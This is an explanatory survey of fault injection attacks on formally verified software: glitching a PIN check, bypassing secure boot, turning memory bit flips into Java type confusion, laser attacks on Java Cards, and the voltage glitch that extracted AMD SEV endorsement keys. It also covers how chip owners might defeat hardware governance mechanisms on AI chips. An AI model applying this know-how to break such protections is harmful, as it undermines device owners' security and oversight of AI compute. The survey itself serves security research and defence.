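# Fault injection attacks against formally verified code on chips the attacker owns

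## What a software proof assumes about the chip, and how a fault breaks it

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it computes something wrong at a moment useful to the attacker. The disturbance can be a brief drop in the supply voltage, a shortened tick of the clock, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light. Accidental faults came first, and in 1975 researchers described cosmic rays upsetting digital circuits in satellites. In 1997 Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that one faulty computation can reveal the secret key behind an RSA signature. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists a smart meter, a Starlink terminal, the Nintendo Switch and cryptocurrency wallets among the products since attacked this way.

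A program is formally verified when a machine-checked mathematical proof shows that it meets a written specification under stated assumptions. One of those assumptions is nearly always that the chip executes each instruction as its manual describes. Fault injection breaks that assumption, even if the program has no bugs. This hardly matters for a server in a guarded room, but it is a serious threat when the attacker owns the chip.

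### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides what memory and devices each program may use. Its functional correctness proof, finished in 2009, shows that the kernel's C code behaves only as its specification describes. It also rules out buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and several other kinds of bug. On some processors, a further proof extends the result to the binary code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

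In more than 15 years of testing and deployment, the seL4 developers know of no functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, they found small defects in every category that the proof leaves out, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those omissions. On ARM processors they include about 340 lines of assembly code, the management of caches and address translation, and about 1,200 lines that run at start-up. The entry on hardware is short: "we assume the hardware works correctly". The developers spell out that this means hardware which nobody has tampered with, which behaves as the formal model predicts, and which runs within its operating conditions. A glitch (one brief disturbance, most often of the supply voltage or the clock) violates all of that at once. They also concede that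 the proof's predictions lapse if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes memory.

A software proof treats the processor as a function, *step*, which the provers take from the instruction set, the published description of what each machine instruction does. Given the contents of the registers and memory, *step* returns their contents one instruction later. The theorem covers every run of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which each sᵢ₊₁ = *step*(sᵢ), and no others. If a disturbance moves the chip from sᵢ to a state other than *step*(sᵢ), the theorem is still true but no longer applies to what the chip is doing.

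For *step* to describe a real chip, several physical layers have to work. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018) arranges them as a stack. Under the instruction set is the microarchitecture, the circuits that carry out the instructions, including pipeline stages and registers that software cannot see. Those circuits need correct timing and clean voltage levels, which they get only while the temperature, power supply and electromagnetic surroundings stay normal. An attacker can interfere at any of these levels, and the effects appear in the software.

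### How a disturbance becomes a wrong stored value

Almost every digital chip works to a clock. At each tick its registers, which are small storage cells, take in new values. Between the registers sits logic that computes the next values from the current ones, and the logic needs time. Write T for the time between ticks, d for the delay along the slowest path through the logic, and s for the setup time, the short interval before a tick during which a register's input must hold still. The circuit works as long as

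T ≥ d + s.

When the inequality fails, a register samples an input that has not settled and may store a wrong value. If it does, everything downstream processes that value as if it were correct.

A clock glitch makes one tick arrive early, which shortens T, the left side of the inequality. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2023) explain in *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* that only some of the signals have reached the registers by then. A voltage glitch leaves T unchanged but increases d, on the right side, because transistors switch more slowly on a lower supply voltage. Liu and colleagues review experiments in which the two kinds of glitch produced identical faults, as the inequality would suggest. A register can also fail when its input changes too soon after the tick. He, Su and Yang (2025), in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor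 with End-to-End Design Automation*, count failures from both late and early changes as timing faults.

An attacker can inject an electromagnetic pulse without electrical contact by holding a small coil over the chip. The pulse induces currents in the loops of the power and ground wiring, which makes the supply voltage swing in one part of the chip. One explanation is that this swing acts as a local voltage glitch and slows the nearby logic. Another is that it disrupts sampling and pushes registers towards 0 or 1. Both effects may occur in the same attack, according to experiments that Liu and colleagues cite.

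A laser can cause a fault without violating the circuit's timing limits. The beam frees electric charge where it passes through a transistor, and the resulting brief current can change a gate's output or a memory cell's contents. Cosmic rays cause faults in much the same way, but an attacker can choose where to aim the laser.

The four methods differ a good deal in reach and cost. Liu and colleagues estimated the costs below from retail prices, and the reach figures come from Yuce and colleagues.

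| Method | Part of the chip affected | Equipment, US dollars | Must the package be opened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Whole chip, in one chosen cycle | 50–600 | No, but the chip must take its clock from outside |
| Voltage glitch | Whole chip, for a brief moment | 50–600 | No |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A region on the scale of a millimetre | 4,000 to over 10,000 | No |
| Laser | Micrometres, down to a single transistor | 500 to over 50,000 | Yes |

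Liu and colleagues also report success rates of 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and close to 100% for lasers. Each figure comes from a different experiment on a different target, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Their survey also includes a clock glitch that worked every time, on a device the attackers had studied thoroughly beforehand. Lasers have drawbacks besides their price. Opening the package is laborious, the light can ruin the chip, and small transistors are hard to hit. Experimenters have flipped individual bits on chips with 90- and 45-nanometre features, with some limitations at 45 nanometres, but current AI chips have much smaller features. However, an attacker who only wants a decision to come out wrong may not need to hit one particular bit.

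He and colleagues argue that cheap light sensors spread across the chip will stop most laser attacks, since defending costs so much less than attacking. They therefore concentrate on timing faults. This is a sensible bet against a hobbyist, but it looks weaker against a government or a large company, since either can easily afford 50,000 dollars.

### Fault models

Nobody can list every way a pulse might upset billions of transistors. Even after a successful attack, the exact physical cause is usually hard to determine, as *On the Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (2023) acknowledges. Researchers therefore use a fault model, which states precisely which faults an attacker can cause, how many, and where.

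Tan and colleagues define fault resistance for circuits. A fault is a triple (σ, β, τ), where σ is the clock cycle, β is the gate the fault hits, and τ is the fault type, which sets the gate's output to 1, sets it to 0, or flips it. An attack is a set of these triples. A circuit resists n faults if, for every input and every permitted attack of at most n faults, it either produces the correct output or raises an error flag. The definition also includes a list of gates assumed to be immune to faults, usually those in the checking circuitry. This list is worth examining closely in any such proof, because a real laser can hit those gates too.

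Fault models for software describe the damage at the level of instructions. The most widely used is the instruction skip, in which the program behaves as if one instruction were missing. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (Moro, Heydemann and colleagues, 2014) collects reports of skips caused by clock glitches, voltage glitches and laser shots on several kinds of processor. An attack can also skip several instructions in a row. Fraunhofer AISEC's *A Study on Hardware Attacks against Microcontrollers* (2023), a report for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, surveys attacks that include one that skipped six.

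A broader model lets the fault corrupt an instruction into a different one. Flipping one bit in the opcode, the part of an instruction that specifies the operation, can turn a subtraction into an addition. Flipping a bit elsewhere can make the instruction read the wrong register or write its result to the wrong place. A skip is the special case in which the replacement instruction changes nothing important. In 2014 Moro and colleagues thought it very hard to control which instruction results, and knew of no practical attack that relied on doing so. But Yuce and colleagues describe a later attack in which Timmers and coworkers used a voltage glitch to corrupt a load instruction so that it put a value of their choosing into the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction.

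A fault can corrupt data while leaving every instruction intact, and the effect then depends on which instruction uses the flipped bit. Yuce and colleagues note that a flip during an addition may leave one wrong bit in the sum, while the same flip during a load from memory changes the address, so the processor fetches an unrelated value. If the flip hits the flags that record the result of a comparison, the program takes the wrong branch, which many researchers treat as a separate fault model. A skip affects one execution of one instruction, but a flipped bit in memory stays until something overwrites it or the device restarts.

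Nobody has settled how broad a fault model should be. A narrow model makes proofs easier but omits real faults, while a broad one can make every program look hopelessly vulnerable. Liu and colleagues complain that existing analysis tools mark nearly every line of code as vulnerable, which gives a programmer little to act on. They would include only physically plausible faults. For instance, if a program encodes "yes" and "no" as two bytes that differ in all eight bits, they do not count a fault that turns one into the other.

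Some faults also don't fit the usual models. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) studies CHERI, a processor extension that attaches bounds and permissions to every pointer and has the hardware check them at each memory access. CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from its guarantee. In an emulator, Schreyer suppressed the check inside a store instruction but let the store itself go ahead. A model of skipped instructions can't represent this fault, because the instruction still ran. One such fault was enough to hijack a program in the case most favourable to the attacker, and all four kinds of attack that Schreyer tried succeeded with one or two precisely placed faults. These fault counts are lower bounds, because the emulator places faults with a precision that laboratory attacks don't achieve.

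### A PIN check with one instruction missing

A simplified version of VerifyPIN shows what a fault does to a proof. VerifyPIN is a PIN-checking routine from *FISSC* (Dureuil, Petiot and colleagues, 2016), a benchmark collection for research on fault injection. In the version here, line 4 stands for a short loop and each other line stands for one machine instruction, on a processor that keeps the routine's values in registers.

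```
1   authenticated := 0
2   if tries = 0, go to line 8
3   tries := tries - 1
4   d := number of digits in which entered and stored PIN differ
5   if d is not 0, go to line 8
6   tries := 3
7   authenticated := 1
8   return
```

The proof must show that if *authenticated* is 1 when the routine returns, then the entered PIN matched the stored PIN and *tries* was above zero at the start. This must hold for every entered PIN, every stored PIN and every starting value of *tries*.

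The proof is short. Line 1 sets *authenticated* to 0, and only line 7 sets it to 1. To reach line 7, the processor must pass line 5 without jumping, which the instruction set's definition of that branch allows only if d is 0. Line 4 ensures that d is 0 only if the PINs agree in every digit. The processor must also pass line 2 without jumping, so *tries* was not zero. A proof assistant would accept each of these steps.

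Suppose the attacker enters a wrong PIN and a glitch makes the processor skip line 5. The processor computes d and continues straight to line 6, where it restores the three tries, sets *authenticated* to 1 and returns. The device is now open despite the wrong PIN, so the property is false for this run. This can happen even though the program has no bug and the proof has no error, because the proof assumes that the chip executes the conditional branch at line 5.

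Skipping other lines can also help an attacker. Without line 3, a wrong guess does not reduce *tries*, and an attacker who can repeat that skip may be able to try all 10,000 four-digit PINs. Without line 2, a locked device accepts one more guess, and if *tries* is an unsigned byte, subtracting 1 from 0 sets it to 255. Without line 1, a wrong PIN may succeed because a 1 is left over from the last legitimate user. Skipping line 7 only inconveniences a user who entered the right PIN.

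The benchmark's own code has stronger protection than this, but it can still accept a wrong PIN. The version that Dureuil and colleagues print uses distinctive bit patterns for "true" and "false" instead of 1 and 0, and has an extra test to catch a comparison loop that ended early. Lazart, an analysis tool that looks for branches an attacker could invert, found two places where inverting one test lets in a wrong PIN. It also found an attack that needs four inversions, one for each digit. A second tool, Celtic, tried every possible replacement of each single byte in the compiled program and found 432 successful attacks. Some of them need only one corrupted jump to achieve what took four inversions in Lazart's attack. The number of faults an attack needs therefore depends on the fault model as well as the program.

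Researchers still use the VerifyPIN routine. *InjectV* (2026), a simulator of faults in RISC-V processors, generated about 5,000 candidate faults for each variant of it. The simulator counts an attack as successful if the routine accepts a wrong PIN or if the counter resets and allows more guesses. Many of the faults it picked out hit the deciding branch directly, bypassing the protections the programmers had added.

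### Boot ROM and secure boot

A similar check runs when a device starts. The first code a chip runs is its boot ROM, which the manufacturer fixes in silicon and nobody can later replace. Under secure boot, the boot ROM verifies a digital signature on the next piece of software before running it. That software verifies the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. The chain has to start with something the attacker cannot rewrite, so the boot ROM and the key (or a fingerprint of the key) are stored in the chip itself. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, without such a starting point attackers who reach the firmware storage can install malicious code that survives every restart.

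At each link the program makes a check much like line 5 and stops if the signature is invalid. A fault that removes the check lets the chip run whatever the attacker has placed in storage. Timmers and coworkers used their corrupted load instruction to get past secure boot in this way and run unsigned code. Vasselle and coworkers did so by using a laser to reset one bit in the register that records the processor's privilege level. Yuce and colleagues describe both attacks.

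The seL4 proof assumes that the kernel has already been loaded correctly into memory. If a fault during start-up makes the chip load different code, the proof doesn't apply to the program that is running, and none of the proven properties are guaranteed. If the weakness is in the boot ROM, it can't be fixed on chips already sold.

### Why the owner is a strong attacker

Security evaluators often ask how long the attacker has the device. Fraunhofer AISEC contrasts an "evil maid", who has between a few minutes and a day and must leave no trace, with a thief, who has much longer and need not worry about damaging the device. The theft victim's only remaining remedy is to notice the loss and revoke the secrets stored on the device. An owner who attacks their own chip has as much freedom as the thief, and there is no theft victim to notice and revoke the secrets.

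Owners can also buy spare chips to practice on. They can run any software on a spare, see where faults land, and destroy it without losing the target. For a chip whose layout is secret, Schreyer describes a general procedure of resetting the chip to a known state, injecting a fault, comparing the actual output with the expected output, and repeating until the results form a map. The map will not fit the next chip perfectly, but it is a much better starting point than no map.

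The hardest part of an attack is usually timing the fault, but repeated attempts can make up for much of the imprecision. *Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (2019) points out that the attacker only has to keep injecting faults until the wanted effect occurs. Irregular timing inside a fast processor helps a little, because repeated attempts with the same delay hit the program at slightly different points. The experiment was easier than a real attack because the test program signalled when to begin.

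The arithmetic of patience is simple. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and the attacker makes one attempt per second. Someone limited to ten attempts has about a 0.01% chance of success. An owner who leaves the equipment running waits 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, on average for the first success. The chance of success passes 50% after about 19 hours and 95% after about three and a half days. Attacking ten chips in parallel cuts the average wait to under three hours. For this reason, Liu and colleagues regard the average time to success as a better measure of feasibility than the success rate. An attack that works 0.1% of the time at a thousand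 attempts a minute takes one minute on average, while one that works 1% of the time at ten attempts a minute takes ten minutes.

In the formula, a defender can reduce either the probability of success per attempt or n, the number of attempts. Redundancy is meant to reduce the probability by doing or storing the same thing more than once, so that a fault shows up as a mismatch. If success needs two independent faults in the same run, each with that p, the probability per attempt falls to 1 in 10 billion and the average wait grows to about 317 years. But the faults may not be independent, because one disturbance of the power supply reaches the whole chip. To limit n, a chip could disable itself permanently after ten suspicious events, and the owner would then use up about 10,000 chips per success, on the same invented p. But something on the chip has to count those events, and as in the PIN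 example, one skipped instruction can defeat a counter.

A processor that enforces rules on an AI chip is in this attacker's hands by design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a guarantee processor, a small trusted processor that checks compliance with agreed rules on the chip's use, next to the AI chip in a secure enclosure, a casing that reveals tampering or disables the device when someone opens it. The buyer keeps the whole assembly and gains by defeating it whenever a rule restricts what the buyer wants to do. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) accordingly assumes a nation-state with physical access that is openly trying to unlock its chips. Such an owner would have plenty of spare chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.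 Some of the needed protections already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says Nvidia's H100 has secure boot, which relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. The security logic on the small control processors inside Nvidia's chips appears to be formally verified, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). But that paper also says Nvidia did not claim that its protections for confidential computing withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A guarantee processor would have to withstand such tampering, including voltage glitches and any other attack that gets through the enclosure.

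## Type-safe Java programs and memory errors

A Java virtual machine runs programs supplied as bytecode, a compact set of instructions for an imaginary processor, by carrying out each instruction on the real one. Often there is no reason to trust the bytecode's author. An operating system would use the processor's memory hardware to confine each program to its own region of memory. The Java virtual machine instead lets untrusted programs share memory with its own trusted code and relies on types to keep them apart.

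### What a bytecode verifier checks

A type specifies what kind of thing a value is, such as a whole number or a reference to an object of class A. A reference is usually implemented as a memory address, but a Java program can get one only by creating an object or by copying a reference from somewhere it can already reach. A language is type-safe if no program can use a value as something it is not, for instance by treating a number as a reference. Type safety therefore protects memory by preventing a program from accessing an object to which it has no reference.

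The bytecode verifier enforces this by examining a program before it runs. It checks that the file has the right structure, that the code is well formed and that every operation is type-safe (Dubreuil, 2016, *Java Card security, Software and Combined attacks*). To check type safety, the verifier works through the code using types in place of values. At an instruction that adds two numbers, for example, it confirms that the top two items on the operand stack (where instructions leave their intermediate results) are numbers, and records that one number replaces them. Because the check doesn't depend on the actual values, a single analysis covers every possible run.

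The virtual machine can then skip many tests, which saves time at every access. When an accepted program reads the third field of an A object, the machine fetches the field directly from its address. It doesn't test whether the object belongs to class A, because the verifier has already ruled out anything else.

Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, point out that researchers had already proved Java's type system sound and had checked such proofs by computer for parts of the language. A soundness proof usually goes by induction. Every value starts with its declared type, and each instruction of an accepted program preserves this property, so it holds throughout the run. Like the seL4 proof, this argument no longer applies once a fault has changed a value. The machine won't catch the error either, because it has dropped the tests that might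 have caught it. Govindavajhala and Appel call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack, in which something changes between the check and the use.

### A program that waits for a bit flip

To exploit this, Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that the verifier accepts because it breaks no rule. It declares two classes, A and B, whose objects have the same size. In the simplest version, each object has seven fields. In a B object, all seven hold references to A objects. In an A object, the third holds a reference to a B object, the sixth holds an integer, and the rest hold references to A objects.

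The program creates a single A object and fills the memory with as many B objects as the machine allows. It sets every field of type A in every object to point to the A object, so most of the memory contains copies of that object's address. It then rereads these fields until one differs from the original reference.

Suppose that each object occupies 32 bytes, with a four-byte header and seven four-byte fields. The A object is at address 4096, and B objects follow directly after it. A fault flips one bit in a reference to the A object, changing the address from 4096 to 4160. The program follows the altered reference and reads the third field, which in an A object would be a reference to a B object. That field starts 12 bytes in, so the machine reads from address 4172. The object at 4160 is a B object, and its third field, like nearly every other field, contains 4096. The program now has a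 reference of type B to address 4096, as well as its original reference of type A to the same address.

A flip that changed 4096 to 4104 would also have worked, because the machine would have fetched the contents of address 4116, which is the fifth field of the A object and also contains 4096. The attack fails only for flips in the lowest two bits, which produce misaligned addresses, and in the highest few, which produce addresses outside the program's memory. In the best case, 26 of the 32 bits in each reference were usable.

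Once one object has two types, the program can use numbers as addresses. The sixth field is an integer in type A and a reference in type B, so the program can store a number of its choice there and then follow it as a reference. It can then read and write anywhere in the virtual machine's memory, and from there run its own machine code. A simpler option is to edit the object that holds Java's file access rules.

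### The measured success rate

Govindavajhala and Appel first tested the attack by flipping bits in software. On a machine with 1 GB of memory, a larger version of the program running on IBM's virtual machine could create about 422,000 objects with 249 reference fields each. With 26 usable bits per field, about 2.7 billion of the 3.9 billion bits in the program's address space were usable, so a random single-bit error there had about a 70% chance of giving the attacker control.

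A real error can also land in memory that belongs to something else. In a second experiment, they flipped a random bit anywhere in the physical memory of a machine with 128 MB. The program took over IBM's virtual machine in 998 of 3,032 trials, or 33%, and Sun's in 112 of 292, or 38%. With IBM's, about 13% of the errors crashed the virtual machine or the operating system, and the rest did nothing. An attacker can simply wait after a harmless error, so the more useful figure is the chance of succeeding before a crash. If each error succeeds with probability p and causes a crash with probability q, that chance is

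p / (p + q),

which comes to about 71% here. A more cautious version of the program, which follows only those altered references that it can recognise as safe, reaches about 94%.

These rates are high because the attacker wrote the program. Govindavajhala and Appel cite an earlier study of ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, in which a random error in the code compromised security only about 0.1% of the time.

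To cause physical errors, they first considered several kinds of radiation. Alpha particles don't get through a millimetre of plastic, X-rays have little effect on memory chips, and getting a suitable neutron source might have required working in the oil drilling industry. Instead, they opened the case of a desktop PC and heated the memory chips with a spotlight bulb until isolated bits began to change, at between 80 and 100 °C. The attack worked against both virtual machines after about a minute of heating. In about 15 trials on IBM's virtual machine, the success rate roughly matched the predicted 71%.

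Too much heat caused so many errors that the operating system damaged its own files on disk and needed reinstalling. Govindavajhala and Appel assumed that a real attacker could not open the case and would have to heat the machine from outside. An attacker who owns the chip can open the case, unless a secure enclosure prevents it.

### A proved verifier on a smart card

Java Card is a reduced form of Java for smart cards, including bank cards and SIM cards. Many of these cards accept new programs after the holder has received them. A full verifier needs more time and memory than a card can easily spare, so it usually runs on another computer before the program is loaded, and the card depends on someone else having done the check.

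In *Increasing Smart Card Dependability* (2002), Casset and Lanet reported the first Java Card verifier developed with formal proof, which ran on a real card chip with 3 kB of working memory. They used the B method, in which developers refine an abstract specification in steps until it is close to ordinary code, proving at each step that the new version agrees with the previous one. To fit the verifier on the chip, they moved part of the work to a tool outside the card. This tool computes the types that must hold at each point the program can jump to, and attaches them to the program as a certificate. The verifier on the card uses the certificate to check the program in time proportional to the program's length.

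The proof work exposed 29 errors, and testing then found another 23. Of those 23, 14 came from turning the informal requirements into a formal model and 9 from the prototype tools that translated the model into C. The proof covered neither step. The verifier also left out subroutines, a bytecode feature.

Proving a verifier correct is still well worth doing. Dubreuil rates verifier flaws as the most powerful basis for a purely software attack, because one malicious program can in theory work on every make of card. But the proof covers only the verifier's check of a program, and a physical fault can change what the program does after that check.

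### A legal program and a laser

The specification for Java Card 3 Connected Edition made on-card verification compulsory, which seemed to end attacks that used badly typed programs. In 2010 Barbu, Thiebeauld and Guerin bypassed this defence by combining a program that passes verification with laser fault injection. Bouffard (2014), in *A Generic Approach for Protecting Java Card™ Smart Card Against Software Attacks*, describes the attack in detail.

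Their program has three classes. An A object contains 256 bytes, a B object contains one number, and a C object contains one reference to an A object. The program converts a B object to Object, the general class that includes all others, and then casts it to C so that the machine will treat it as a C from then on. The verifier can't reject this cast because an Object might be a C. Java therefore checks the cast during the run with an instruction called *checkcast*, which looks up the object's real class. Normally *checkcast* raises an exception and the attempt fails.

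Barbu, Thiebeauld and Guerin used the laser to stop *checkcast* from raising the exception. They could find the right moment because the exception is visible in the card's power consumption. After the fault, the number in the B object and the reference in the supposed C object occupy the same memory. The program writes an address as a number, follows it as a reference and reads the 256 bytes there. It can read and write the card's memory by repeating this with other addresses.

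The verifier made no mistake here, because the program never confuses two types as long as *checkcast* works. A verifier on the card can stop a badly typed program from being installed, as Bouffard observes, but a laser can make a well-typed program badly typed after it is installed. *On the security of Java Card platforms against hardware attacks* (Barbu, 2012) showed that similar combinations also defeat control-flow integrity and the isolation between applications.

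*Java Card combined attacks with localization-agnostic fault injection* (Lancia, 2012) adapts the memory-filling trick to smart cards. The laser still has to hit at the right moment, but where it hits matters much less. On modern cards, a reference is a position in a table of objects, not an address, so flipping a bit in it selects a different object. Since all but one of the attacker's objects are B objects, the program very likely gets a B object labelled as an A.

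Memory on a card is scarce, so Lancia calculated the best way to fill it. Using more objects takes more space for headers, but putting more fields in each object requires more code to test them. On a card with 80 kB of permanent memory, the best layout was 519 objects with 61 references each. At two bytes each, the references take up 63,318 bytes, so a fault at a random place in that memory hits one about 79% of the time. Lancia tested this only in a simulator, where faults in most of the memory caused a type confusion. The 79% assumes a fault has occurred, and permanent memory is considerably harder to disturb than a PC's memory.

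### Error-correcting memory and checks at run time

Govindavajhala and Appel recommend error-correcting memory, which stores 72 bits for every 64 bits of data. The extra bits let it correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Most desktop PCs lacked it in 2003. They estimated that it added about 3% to the cost of a PC, which was probably more than the seller's profit. Lancia agrees that this kind of memory protection is effective against the simulated attack.

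The usual designs for error-correcting memory are meant to handle errors caused by cosmic rays, and three flipped bits in one word can go undetected. The attack program can use such errors too. Even if six bits of one reference flip at random, about a quarter of the results are usable. Three flips almost never happen by chance without smaller errors appearing first, so Govindavajhala and Appel suggest logging every corrected error and shutting the machine down after a burst of them. This does not stop an attacker who causes a three-bit error before enough corrected errors have been logged to trigger the shutdown.

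The protection also has to cover the whole path between memory and processor, because the attack works wherever along that path the reference is corrupted. It does little against a laser that disturbs the execution of *checkcast* without changing memory.

The alternative is to put back the tests that verification had made unnecessary. *Embedded Eavesdropping on Java Card* (Barbu, Giraud and Guerin, 2012) distinguishes "defending" virtual machines, which make such tests at run time, from "offensive" ones, which rely entirely on the verifier. A defending machine can detect that an object has the wrong class even if the fault came long after verification. The tests use time and memory, which are scarce on a card, and they vary between manufacturers. Java Cards also have a firewall that checks which application owns an object before allowing access, but in Lancia's experiments, badly typed code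 could still gain illegal access on modern virtual machines. The firewall usually reads the owner from the object's header, and a forged reference can make it read unrelated data as a header.

A fault can also hit the run-time test itself. Barbu and colleagues consider the buffer that carries all messages between a card and its reader. Programs may use the buffer but must not keep a reference to it, and the virtual machine tests for this whenever a program stores a reference. A single fault that makes this test take the wrong branch lets a legal program keep the reference permanently. The program may then be able to read messages meant for other applications, even encrypted ones, since cards often decrypt them in the same buffer. *Java Card Operand Stack* (2011) includes an attack on the data instead of the test. A fault changes a true-or-false value on its way to the stack, and the branch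 that depends on it goes the wrong way.

A programmer can run each important test twice, so that one fault is no longer enough. Bouffard gives the example of confirming a second time that the PIN was valid before a sensitive operation. This makes the program larger and slower, though, and Java is already slower than native code. The programmer also has to make sure that the compiler doesn't remove the second test as dead code.

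## The security processors in AMD servers and the Xbox One

A server or games console runs far more code than a smart card, on much larger processors, and nobody expects all of it to withstand a hostile owner. AMD's server chips and Microsoft's Xbox One therefore each contain a second, much smaller processor that starts first, guards the keys and checks the software that runs next. This processor has to stay trustworthy even when the person who controls the rest of the machine attacks it.

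There is no report that anyone formally verified the boot ROM of either processor. But neither attack needed a software bug, so proving the boot code correct would not have stopped them. The two processors are related. AMD used to call its version the Platform Security Processor, and the Xbox One has one on its main chip, apparently running Microsoft's own code, according to *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)* by Emily, Torus and tuxuser.

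### What the AMD Secure Processor protects

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. The hypervisor, the program that runs them, can normally read all their memory, and so can an administrator who controls the hypervisor. In 2016 AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) to prevent this. The server's memory controller encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, and only the AMD Secure Processor can access those keys. One later extension also encrypts register contents, and another, SEV-SNP, stops the hypervisor from rearranging or overwriting a virtual machine's memory.

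Customers also need to know that the remote server has an AMD chip with SEV enabled. The Secure Processor therefore signs an attestation report, which includes a fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial state. It signs with an endorsement key, which it derives from secrets fused into that chip. AMD publishes certificates for these keys so customers can check the signatures.

All of this depends on the Secure Processor running AMD's software. Its boot ROM reads a public key from a flash memory chip on the motherboard, computes the key's hash and compares it with a hash stored in the ROM. If they match, the ROM uses the key to check the signature on the next piece of software, a small operating system that later loads the SEV firmware. Anyone with access to the server can rewrite the flash memory, so the ROM relies on the hash comparison to reject other people's keys.

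### A fault in the key check

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked that comparison in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*. They put their own public key in the flash memory, along with software signed with the matching private key. Normally the boot ROM would reject the key and stop. They briefly lowered the Secure Processor's supply voltage during the check, and once in several hundred or several thousand attempts the ROM accepted the key. Every later signature check could then work as AMD had designed it, because the attackers' software carried a valid signature from the accepted key.

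The attack did not require knowledge of the ROM's code. The ROM stops reading from the flash memory if it rejects a key and continues if it accepts it. This was visible from outside the chip, so the equipment could detect whether each attempt had worked and restart the server if it hadn't. An earlier attack on Intel processors, VoltPillager, had used similar equipment to disturb protected programs directly. Attacking the security processor suits the attacker better because a failed attempt only requires a restart, and a successful one works against any virtual machine on the server, whatever software the customer runs.

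The attack succeeded on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, which were all the AMD processor generations that supported SEV in 2021. The success rates rose once Buhren and Krachenfels had found the best settings for each chip.

| Generation | Successes in all attempts | Successes with the best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 144 of 110,382 (0.130%) | 36 of 18,309 (0.197%) |
| Zen 2 | 17 of 15,459 (0.11%) | 6 of 3,467 (0.173%) |
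| Zen 3 | 170 of 486,695 (0.035%) | 6 of 4,653 (0.129%) |

Each attempt took about three seconds, most of it spent waiting for the server to restart, so the equipment made about 1,100 attempts an hour. With the best settings, the average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. On every chip, the first success came within six hours of automated searching. The parts cost about 42 dollars.

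These waits don't quite match what the success rates would predict if each attempt were independent. On Zen 1, one success in 509 attempts would mean an average wait of about 27 minutes, twice the reported figure. The same calculation for Zen 3 gives 41 minutes, slightly less than reported. Buhren and Krachenfels warn that the rates don't give a reliable worst case because the successes were unevenly spread over time.

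### Reading other people's virtual machines

Code running on the Secure Processor can expose a virtual machine's memory in at least two ways. One uses SEV's debugging command, which decrypts this memory. The firmware normally allows the command only if the customer agreed to debugging when the virtual machine was created, but Buhren and Krachenfels changed the firmware to ignore the customer's choice. They tested this on a Zen 2 server with the latest SEV firmware AMD had published. The attestation report still looks correct, because the fingerprint in it covers the customer's virtual machine and not the altered firmware. The attack requires physical access to the server hosting the victim's virtual machine, or to a prepared server that an insider can move it to.

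The other method uses extracted endorsement keys and requires no physical access to the victim's server. With SEV-SNP, a customer can use a migration agent, which moves the virtual machine between servers and holds the key to its memory during the move. An insider at the cloud company could buy any SEV-capable processor, extract its endorsement key and sign a false attestation report for a malicious migration agent. If the customer accepts the report, the agent can decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The insider still needs access to the company's management software. On systems without SEV-SNP, the extracted key must also come from the same processor generation as the victim's server, and the cloud company's certificate authority may have to sign it.

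Buhren and Krachenfels signed the title of their paper with the keys to prove that they had them, and anyone can check the signatures against AMD's published certificates. They concluded that SEV's remote attestation was broken on all three generations.

### Why a firmware update could not cure it

In 2019, Buhren and other coworkers had extracted endorsement keys from Zen 1 processors through flaws in the firmware. These keys could not be revoked, so fixing the firmware did not stop anyone from using keys already stolen. For SEV-SNP, AMD had therefore made the endorsement key depend on the firmware's version number.

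The scheme starts with a secret s₂₅₅, which the boot ROM derives from the chip's fuses, and applies a hash function H repeatedly:

s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on down to s₀.

Firmware with version number v gets the secret sᵥ, which is computed by applying H 255 − v times. Since nobody can practically reverse H, someone who knows s₃ can compute s₂ but not s₄. If a flaw in version 3 leaks s₃, AMD releases version 4 and customers stop accepting reports from older versions, which makes the stolen secret useless. The real scheme repeats this step for eight version numbers, four of them reserved for future use.

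The weakness is that the boot ROM reads the version number from the header of the software it is about to start, and relies on AMD's signature to guarantee that the header is accurate. After the fault, the ROM accepted software that the attackers had signed themselves, with the version number set to 255. It then passed secrets from the top of the chain to this software. From these, Buhren and Krachenfels derived valid endorsement keys for every possible firmware version on their Zen 3 chip, including versions that AMD had not yet written.

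An update therefore can't help, because AMD cannot change the boot ROM or the fused secrets in a chip it has sold, and the attacker can already compute the key for the next version. The 2019 attack relied on firmware flaws, which a proof might have caught. Nobody had found comparable flaws in Zen 2 or Zen 3, but in 2021 fault injection made the same attacks possible again without any flaw in the firmware.

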